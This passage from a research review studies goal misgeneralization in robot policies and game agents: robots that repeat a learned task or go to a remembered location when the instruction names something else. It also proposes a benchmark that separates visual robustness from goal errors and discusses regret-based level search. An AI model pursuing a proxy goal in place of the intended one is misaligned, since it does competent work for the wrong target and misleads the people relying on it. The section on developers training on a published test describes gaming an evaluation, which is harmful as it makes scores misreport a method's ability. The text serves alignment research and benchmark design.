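| Lian and colleagues, trained without instructions | 90.2 | 99.6 | 86.0 | 9.8 |
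| OpenVLA-OFT, instruction removed | 83.2 | 98.2 | 85.0 | 10.0 |
| π0.5, instruction removed | 68.2 | 56.6 | 71.6 | 10.2 |
| π0, instruction removed | 28.0 | 26.8 | 15.6 | 3.4 |

The scores near 10% on Goal match what a robot would get by always doing the same one of the ten tasks. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) reports this behaviour in OpenVLA-OFT. When the instructions were unreadable, it carried out a default task, such as turning on the stove, whatever the intended task was. Fei and colleagues instead report that a blank instruction caused a large drop in OpenVLA-OFT's score only on Long. The 2026 results fit the design of the suites better.

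The two kinds of control test different things. Training a model without instructions tests the benchmark, much as a blind agent does in Procgen. If the model still scores high, the benchmark can't show whether any model follows instructions. But a model may use instructions even where it doesn't need them, so the small gap on RoboCasa doesn't establish Lian and colleagues' claim that standard models ignore language.

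Running a trained model without an instruction tests that model, but a blank instruction is unfamiliar to it. The low scores for π0 show that it needs an instruction to act well, but not that it uses the instruction to find the right object.

### What the robots do instead

Fang and colleagues also built LIBERO-CF, which gives the robot new but feasible instructions in familiar LIBERO scenes. They scored each episode against both the new instruction and the task the model had learned in that scene. The figures are percentages of episodes, averaged over LIBERO-CF's four suites.

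| Model | Touches the requested object | Touches the old target | Completes the new task | Completes the old task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7 | 83.6 | 0.4 | 78.6 |
| π0 | 28.8 | 63.0 | 9.6 | 45.0 |
| π0.5 | 30.8 | 65.6 | 13.2 | 60.9 |

The models fail partly because they lack skill and partly because the old target distracts them. In one suite, Fang and colleagues removed the old target from the scene and kept the new instructions. The share of episodes in which the three models touched the requested object rose from 39% to 64%, and their average success rate rose from 20% to 40%.

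"Ignoring the instruction" describes some models better than others. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguished two shortcuts. A robot may do whatever task it learned in the scene, or it may go to where the named object stood in training. If the tester moves the target and keeps the instruction, both shortcuts lead to the same spot. Five of the six models went to that spot almost every time, while π0.5 reached the moved object in 42 of 200 episodes.

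To tell the shortcuts apart, Zhang and colleagues kept the scene the same but changed the instruction to name another object in it. OpenVLA-OFT, SmolVLA and TurboVLA still went to the old target. π0 and π0-FAST went to where the newly named object had stood in training, and π0.5 usually did too. These three models responded to the instruction, but they used it to select a position learned in training instead of locating the object visually.

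Chen and colleagues labelled what π0.5 did in 381 episodes with altered scenes or instructions. In 69% of episodes, it performed a familiar behaviour, either from the original task or from another task it had learned. In 27%, it followed the new requirement at least approximately, and in 4% its movements became incoherent.

When Chen and colleagues shifted the target by 10 centimetres, π0.5 adjusted its reach, so it wasn't simply replaying fixed movements either. They then combined a shift with a swap of two objects. In all nine such episodes, the robot followed the shifted object that now stood in the target's old place, even though the instruction named the other one.

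### Which models pass

*GE-Act 2.0* (2026) reports the clearest success. When the developers changed the instruction while the robot was moving towards an object, it briefly continued, then turned and grasped the new target. Earlier and weaker versions often continued with the old task. This is encouraging, but the developers designed the tests themselves, and a demonstration of this kind is weaker evidence than success rates on a shared benchmark.

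On LIBERO-PRO's changed tasks, Kondoh and colleagues' method, CounterAlign, succeeded 63% of the time in the Spatial suite, the best result in their comparison, but only 26% of the time in the Object suite. The method pairs recorded movements with the wrong instructions and trains a reward model to recognise most of these pairs as mismatches. It then uses that reward to retrain the VLA without collecting new recordings. *Leap-VLA* (2026) describes a model that copes with paraphrases and a new table but fails when the task changes, and attributes those failures to the instructions rather than to a lack of manipulation skill.

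Training data that break the link between instruction and movement can help considerably. Chen and colleagues included demonstrations in which the same instruction requires different movements in different scenes. With the same total number of demonstrations, a real robot arm went from succeeding in 3 of 40 trials with objects in new positions to succeeding in 35. However, these trials tested moved targets, not changed instructions.

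The robot also has to be able to tell from the scene which movement is right. In an early version, Chen and colleagues mirrored scenes from front to back, which changed the required movement but left the main landmarks in similar parts of the image. Success on the original Object tasks fell from 94% to 24%.

Fang and colleagues tested changed instructions on a real robot. They trained π0.5 on 20 demonstrations of each main task and zero, one or two demonstrations of each alternative task in the same scene. Across four alternative tasks, the robot succeeded in 3 of 40 trials with no demonstrations of the alternatives, 8 of 40 with one of each, and 22 of 40 with two. The extra demonstrations could have taught the robot to use the instruction, to perform the movement, or both.

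A second method helps to separate these explanations. Fang and colleagues compared the model's planned action with the action it would choose from the image alone, and amplified the difference:

a = a_image + ω(a_full − a_image), with ω > 1

This raised the results to 8, 20 and 30 of 40 using the same demonstrations. Since it added none of the alternative tasks, some of the original failures came from giving the instruction too little weight.

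### Is an ignored instruction a proxy goal?

One reason to treat the two failures alike is that "fetch the object named in the instruction" and "do what this scene usually calls for" lead to the same movements in most LIBERO demonstrations. Chen and colleagues show that a model can fit such data equally well by looking for the named object or by using the instruction to recall a familiar movement. Changing the instruction or position then plays the same role as moving the coin in CoinRun.

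A new instruction changes the robot's target, but the designer's rule, "do what the instruction says", stays fixed, as CoinRun's reward did. The instruction is part of the input, so a robot that had learned the rule would have what it needs to choose correctly. Shah and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization doesn't require a reward either, since they apply it to language models as well.

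The main argument against saying that a robot trained by imitation is pursuing a goal is that imitation trains it to reproduce movements rather than achieve an outcome. A familiar movement in the wrong situation may therefore be a habit. Reaching for an empty spot looks like a habit, while following a shifted object looks more goal-directed, although the robot may only be making small visual corrections to a memorised movement.

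A robot that can't locate the named object in a new place has a capability failure under Shah and colleagues' definition, even if it moves smoothly to the old place. Zhang and colleagues provide unusually direct evidence on this point from π0.5, a model in which the instruction can influence movement either directly or through the model's representation of the image. They blocked each route in turn, without retraining the model, and counted how often the robot reached a moved target.

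| π0.5 | Reaches the moved target, out of 200 |
|---|---|
| Unmodified, under a stricter count | 29 |
| Route through the image blocked | 0 |
| Direct route blocked | 64 |

The model could therefore find the object in some episodes where the direct route would otherwise send the arm to the old place. Strengthening the image route and suppressing the direct one raised the rate of reaching moved targets from 22.0% to 52.6% on the Object suite. π0 never reached the moved target under either block, so it may well lack the ability to do so.

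Adding a reward doesn't necessarily solve the problem, because a reward for the original tasks can't penalise a shortcut that always completes them. RIPT-VLA is OpenVLA-OFT trained further with a reward for completing tasks, yet its LIBERO-Plus scores are within three points of OpenVLA-OFT's for every type of change.

Rewarding a model for completing the changed tasks can teach it to abandon the shortcut, but only if it first succeeds by chance. *Prompt Driven Exploration* (2026) trained π0 with PPO on LIBERO-PRO's changed tasks. Of the tasks π0 had never completed before, one rose to 92% success, but most stayed at 0%, probably because the model never earned a reward to learn from.

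The robot results are good evidence that ambiguous training data can produce competent behaviour aimed at the wrong target, whether or not training uses a reward. They are weaker evidence about how often reinforcement learning produces proxy goals, because imitation and reward give a model different information about its mistakes. Some of π0.5's failures fit the definition of goal misgeneralization reasonably well, since the model could have reached the requested object. The case is less clear for OpenVLA-OFT, which touched the requested object in only 32% of episodes even after the old target was gone.

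## Designing a benchmark that measures both

Most tests so far change either how a scene looks or how the goal relates to its proxy. A benchmark that changed both, separately and together, could measure visual robustness and goal generalization in the same agent and show whether one depends on the other. The design below is a proposal based on the evidence so far.

### Four scores for each agent

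The tester trains an agent, stops its learning, and then runs it on new layouts. Each layout comes in four versions, which combine two appearances with two relationships between the goal and its proxy. The textures and backgrounds are either those from training or changed, and the link between the goal and its proxy is either kept as it was in training or broken.

Let S(a, l) be the percentage of layouts on which the agent reaches the intended goal, given appearance a and link l. Breaking the link then costs the agent

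L(a) = S(a, kept) − S(a, broken)

and the interaction between the two factors is

interaction = L(changed) − L(familiar)

A positive interaction means that the broken link lowers the agent's score more in unfamiliar-looking scenes than in familiar ones. The scores below are invented and describe mice trained in mazes where the cheese was always in one corner.

| Agent | Familiar, link kept | Changed, link kept | Familiar, link broken | Changed, link broken | Interaction |
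|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sees well, seeks the cheese | 95 | 90 | 92 | 87 | 0 |
| Sees well, seeks the corner | 95 | 90 | 5 | 5 | −5 |
| Sees poorly, seeks the cheese | 95 | 40 | 92 | 38 | −1 |
| Sees poorly, seeks the corner | 95 | 40 | 5 | 3 | −53 |
| Seeks the cheese, or the corner if it doesn't recognise the cheese | 95 | 90 | 92 | 10 | +77 |

A visual benchmark produces only the first two scores, which are the same for the first two mice. The third score distinguishes them. The interaction of −53 doesn't indicate robustness, because with the link broken, that mouse already misses nearly all the cheese in familiar scenes, and a new appearance can't lower its score much further.

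The mouse in the last row is the main reason to test both changes together. It does well with new textures because the cheese is still in the corner, and with moved cheese because it recognises the cheese. Only the fourth score, with both changes, shows that it goes to the corner when it doesn't recognise the cheese. A low fourth score can also mean that the mouse can no longer navigate, since two changes together may be harder than either alone, so the tester has to check whether it goes to the corner or gets stuck.

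The benchmark should report all four scores, not their average. An agent with scores of 95, 95, 5 and 5 has the same average as one with 95, 5, 95 and 5, but the first has a problem with its goal and the second with its vision.

The benchmark also needs many layouts. With 100 layouts, a score near 50 has a standard error of 5 points, and the interaction, which combines four scores, has a standard error of about 10 points. With 1,000 layouts, these errors shrink to about 1.6 and 3 points.

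Results can also vary between training runs. If 10% of runs produce an agent that falls back on the proxy, five runs have a 41% chance of including at least one such agent, while 30 runs have a 96% chance. In the simple mazes of Abdel Sadek and colleagues, an ordinary training run took about 40 minutes on one graphics processor, so 30 runs would take about 20 hours. Training on colour images would take longer.

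Each method should train under two conditions, one with no distinguishing levels and one in which they make up 1% of the training levels.

### A maze with matched destinations

Cheese in the Corner is a good basis for a Procgen-style version because the tester can move the cheese without changing the walls. The training mazes have the cheese in the top left corner and a fixed set of wall textures and backgrounds. The tester changes the appearance with new textures and backgrounds but keeps the picture of the cheese the same, so the task stays clear. Changing one visual property at a time is best, as Cherepanov and colleagues did with KAGE-Bench, whose software has 93 separately adjustable settings.

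The path to the cheese has to be equally long in all four versions. Suppose a mouse has a 1% chance of getting stuck at each step. It then reaches cheese 24 steps away on 0.99²⁴ ≈ 79% of levels, but cheese 8 steps away on 0.99⁸ ≈ 92%. If moved cheese is usually closer than the corner, this difference will hide part of the cost of a proxy goal. For the broken link, the tester should therefore choose a cell that satisfies

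d(start, cheese) = d(start, corner)

where d is the length of the shortest path. The best possible return, γ^(d−1), is then the same in both places.

Equal distances also mean that a mouse taking a shortest path to the corner can't pick up the cheese on the way, because every earlier cell on that path is closer to the start than the corner is. CoinRun doesn't prevent this, so a policy from Armstrong and colleagues that always moved or jumped right still got the coin on more than half of the levels. The cheese and the corner should also be at least 10 steps apart, so that the two routes separate well before the end.

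Both destinations have to be reachable. Abdel Sadek and colleagues' generators produced unsolvable mazes about 18% of the time with the cheese in the corner but only 7% with it elsewhere, because walls block off a corner more easily. Even a perfect mouse could therefore solve only about 82% of mazes with the cheese in the corner and 93% with the cheese elsewhere.

Other differences in difficulty, such as the number of dead ends along the way, are harder to calculate. The tester can check for them with a reference agent trained on all the textures with cheese in random places. If this agent scores lower in one of the four versions, that version is harder or its images hide something the mouse needs to see.

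Langosco and colleagues' results suggest that an ordinary agent trained without any distinguishing levels would go to the corner. Its second score would show whether it also has trouble with new textures.

### A robot arm with a target and a decoy

For continuous control, the tester can extend the reacher task from DMControl. The scene contains a ball and a cube, and the arm has to touch the ball. The episode ends when the arm touches either object, with a reward of 1 for the ball and 0 for the cube. Shape defines the goal, and in training the ball's shape always appears together with a second feature.

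| Proxy | Training and link kept | Link broken |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | Red ball, blue cube | Blue ball, red cube |
| Position | Ball on the left, cube on the right | Ball on the right, cube on the left |
| Size | Large ball, small cube | Small ball, large cube |

The tester changes the appearance by altering the background, floor, lighting and arm colour. The ball and the cube keep their colours because recolouring them could also change the link.

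The arm should need about the same time to reach either object. Equal distance in the image does not guarantee this, because some positions require larger joint movements. The tester can measure the time with a controller that knows the true positions. In the size version, a small ball is harder to hit than a large one, so the simulator should count a touch within the same radius for both. Both objects must be clearly visible at the agent's image resolution.

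An agent trained only on red balls has never seen a blue one. To find out whether it can handle a blue ball, the tester can show it one without a cube. An agent that touches the blue ball when it is alone, but goes to the red cube when both are present, has the skill it needs and prefers the wrong object. If the agent ignores the ball when it is alone, the tester cannot tell from this test whether the agent fails to recognise the ball or isn't looking for it.

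Here is an invented result for the colour version:

| Appearance | Link kept | Link broken | Cost of breaking the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 96 | 4 | 92 |
| Orange lighting | 70 | 26 | 44 |

With the link broken, the score rises from 4 to 26 under orange lighting because the arm goes to the red object less often, not because it has become better at finding balls. It touches the red object in 96% of familiar scenes and 70% of orange ones, presumably because the lighting makes the colours harder to tell apart. The interaction of −48 therefore comes from a weaker proxy signal.

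The training scenes fit both "touch the red object" and "touch the ball", so a benchmark that includes both versions of the task has identical training data for each. An agent that chooses the blue ball 80% of the time can score at most 20% when the goal is the red object, and no method can average more than 50% across the two versions. Without training levels that distinguish the goals, the results therefore measure a method's bias and can't show that it is better in general. Under the 1% condition, the rare scenes with swapped colours show which goal is right, so a method can succeed on both versions.

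### Does visual robustness predict goal generalization?

To measure directly how visual robustness relates to learning the right goal, researchers would have to train agents with and without strong visual augmentation and give both groups all four tests. A literature search found no reinforcement learning study that trained agents with strong visual augmentation and then tested them with the goal separated from its proxy, so the relation is unmeasured for such agents.

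*Network Randomization* (2019) tested a method for visual robustness on CoinRun with 34 backgrounds, 6 types of ground and 9 moving obstacles. But the coin was always at the far right, so these levels could not distinguish an agent that had learned to get the coin from one that had learned to move right.

The closest reinforcement learning evidence is a study by Dunion and colleagues in which colour usually indicated which body the agent controlled. SVEA, which learns from both original and augmented images, did poorly when they reversed this correlation. DrQ, another augmentation method, scored lower than SVEA on cartpole (201 against 233) but higher on finger spin (843 against 634). All five methods compared use augmentation, so we can't tell from the study whether it helped.

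Adding the CMID training task to SVEA improved scores both after the reversal and on unseen colours. It is unsurprising that the two improved together, since the misleading feature was itself a colour. CMID helped less when the training correlation reached 0.99, which leaves the same share of counterexamples as the proposed 1% condition.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) reports that giving Atari agents information about objects helped mainly against visual changes and did not remove all shortcuts when the game itself changed. This suggests that an agent can become more robust to visual changes without learning the right goal.

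Robots that learn by imitation provide more direct evidence. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained robot policies on data in which the camera viewpoint indicated the task, then tested them with the viewpoints swapped between tasks. They report that carefully selected augmentation can considerably reduce reliance on such shortcuts.

*Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (Kim, Kim et al., 2026) tests one method, DILL, for both visual robustness and learning the right goal. DILL trains a model to predict features of the near future that stay the same when the viewpoint, background or image quality changes. In one test, the robot was trained on one group of tasks seen only from the left and another seen only from the right, then tested with the views swapped.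 The base model never completed the requested task, and 73% of the time it carried out a task from the group it had seen from that view in training. With DILL, the success rate rose to 58% and the rate of these wrong-group tasks fell to 5%.

On LIBERO-Plus, DILL averaged 69.1% across changes of camera, lighting, background and image noise. The base model averaged 38.2% when trained on the same augmented data, so augmentation alone does not explain DILL's visual robustness. In the swapped-view test, however, the base model was trained without the augmented data, so comparing it with DILL doesn't show how much of the improvement came from augmentation.

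DILL's augmentations vary the viewpoint, which served as the shortcut. Its success is good evidence that learning to ignore a feature prevents the robot from using that feature as a proxy, but doesn't show that the same training would help if the proxy were a location.

A formula from Xing and colleagues helps to explain which kinds of variety matter. Let u stand for the task-relevant features and v for the irrelevant ones, such as the viewpoint. They measure the link between the two as

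2I(u; v) / (H(u) + H(v))

where I is the information that u and v share and H is the variety of each. For two equally large datasets with no tasks or viewpoints in common, this equals 4/(C + 4), where C is the total variety within the datasets. If each dataset has one task and one viewpoint, C is 0 and the link is 1. With four equally common tasks and four viewpoints in each, C is 8 bits and the link falls to 1/3.

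Xing and colleagues conclude that variety within each dataset weakens the link, but in this example the measure falls only because H(u) and H(v) grow. The shared information is still 1 bit, because the viewpoint still reveals which dataset a recording came from. More variety may make the shortcut harder to learn, but removing the shortcut requires showing the same tasks from both sets of viewpoints. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) similarly argues that more data reduces shortcuts only if it adds the relevant variation.

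Augmentation should therefore help when it varies the feature the agent uses as a proxy for the goal. New wall textures should do little to help a mouse that has learned to seek the corner, and changing object colours should do harm if colour marks the goal. The proposed benchmark could test all three predictions.

### Finding a proxy that nobody suspected

This design still requires the tester to guess the proxy before breaking its link to the goal. Trying many features makes missing the proxy less likely, but still possible.

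Abdel Sadek and colleagues offer a partial solution, a search for levels where the agent has high regret, meaning that it falls far short of the best possible return. Instead of maximizing the average return on a fixed mix of levels, they look for the policy π whose regret is smallest on the mix of levels Λ that is worst for it:

minimize over π: max G(π; Λ), over all mixes of levels Λ

Their Theorem 2 states that a policy within ε of the optimum for this objective is also within ε of the best possible return on any later mix of the same possible levels. The proof assumes that the agent can observe the whole level, in which case an ideal policy has no regret on any level. A policy within ε of the ideal therefore has an average regret of at most ε on every mix, including one made up of distinguishing levels.

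The experiments approximated this objective with two existing methods. Prioritized level replay (PLR) keeps a collection of the 4,096 levels with the highest estimated regret. It alternates between estimating the agent's regret on new levels from the generator and training the agent on levels from the collection. ACCEL also makes altered copies of the levels it trains on, for example by adding a wall or moving the mouse's starting point.

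Neither method is given information about the proxy. If a mouse always runs to the corner, it has high regret on levels with the cheese elsewhere, so these levels accumulate in the collection and the mouse trains on them more often. In Cheese in the Corner, all versions of the search taught the mouse the intended goal when distinguishing levels made up 1% of the generator's output, whereas ordinary training needed about 10%. When ACCEL could calculate regret exactly, it worked in all three environments at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels tested, down to 0.001%.

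At α = 0, the generator produces no distinguishing levels, so PLR cannot find any. The main version of ACCEL also failed, because its edits never moved the cheese away from the corner. In another version, the last edit put the cheese in a random place. This version filled its collection with distinguishing levels, and the agents learned the intended goal even at α = 0.

The designer thus doesn't have to know the proxy, but the search must be able to change whatever separates the proxy from the goal. An editor that changed only the walls, for example, would never move the cheese. The edited levels also need a correct reward, because the search uses it to calculate regret.

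Poor estimates of regret can mislead the search. When ACCEL could not calculate the best possible return, it used the highest return achieved on that level so far. This works badly in Keys and Chests, where the distinguishing levels have many keys but few chests, and an agent rarely gets a high return by chance. Suppose the best possible return is close to 3 but no attempt has opened more than one chest. The estimated maximum is then about 1, so an agent that usually opens one chest seems to have almost no regret, although its true regret is about 2.

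With these estimates, ACCEL did worse than ordinary training in Keys and Chests and didn't choose distinguishing levels more often than the generator produced them. Using exact regret solved the problem, but calculating it required comparing 21,600 orders of collecting keys and chests for each level. That would be impractical in most larger games.

Searching for low-return levels instead would avoid estimating a maximum, but it also picks out unsolvable levels. In Cheese in the Corner, for most training shares, about 80% of the levels this search collected were unsolvable, and agents trained with this method did poorly even on ordinary levels.

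Abdel Sadek and colleagues used regret to train agents, but searching for high-regret levels should also work for testing an agent that has finished training. The tester would collect these levels, look for what they have in common, and check where the agent goes in them. If it often goes to the same kind of place, that kind of place is a candidate proxy, and the tester can build matched levels for it. If the agent gets stuck, it probably has a gap in its skill.

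The score should come from new levels, because the search selects the agent's worst cases. If the benchmark tests several agents, the search should cover all of them, or the levels will be unfairly hard for the one it used.

### Training on the published test

Once a benchmark is public, developers can add similar levels to their training data, and a small change to the training levels can be enough to pass. Shah and colleagues found that a CoinRun agent trained with the coin at random spots in the last fifth of the level could also find it elsewhere. A developer could pass a public CoinRun test this way without making the training method any better at handling other proxies. The test would correctly show that this agent had learned to pursue the coin, but it would be misleading about the method.

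The benchmark should use a fixed set of training levels, and its organizers should run the training themselves, as the organizers of the 2020 Procgen competition did. They should also keep some pairings of goal and proxy secret. With six features, such as shape, colour, size, position, texture and movement, there are 30 ways to choose one as the goal and another as the proxy. The organizers could publish 10 of these pairings and use the other 20 for scoring. Outsiders cannot check a secret test, so the organizers should release the levels after each round and prepare new ones for the next.

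Developers might still tune a method to this family of features. If the method then succeeded on the secret pairs under the 1% condition, that would show it can use rare evidence across several proxies, which is more than a method tuned to CoinRun can do. It might still fail on a proxy of another kind, such as following a partner.

### From small games to larger systems

Results from small games may not hold for larger systems. Even within Cheese on a Dish, the share of distinguishing levels needed in training depended on how the input encoded the dish. A threshold such as 1% or 10% is therefore unlikely to apply directly to a robot with a pretrained network.

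However, the basic failure also occurs in larger systems. Xing and colleagues tested three robot policies trained on Open X-Embodiment, a collection of more than a million recorded episodes. When instructed to put a spoon on a towel, all three consistently picked up a Coke, which was a task from a different part of the collection. In another experiment, they trained the π0 policy on one instruction from viewpoint A and another from viewpoint B. When given the second instruction from viewpoint A, the robot carried out the first. These policies learned by imitation, though, rather than from rewards.

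Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that regret-based training could improve with scale, because a more capable system should be better at finding levels where an agent fails. This is plausible but untested, and regret may also become harder to estimate.

Researchers could test how well results in the small games predict results in larger systems by running the same training methods on the maze, the robot arm and a simulated robot that follows instructions, then comparing how the methods rank on the broken-link tests. If the rankings agreed, researchers could use the maze to screen new methods with little compute. If they didn't, a good maze score would be weak evidence of how a method performs on robots, though a bad one would still disprove any claim that the method reliably prevents goal misgeneralization.
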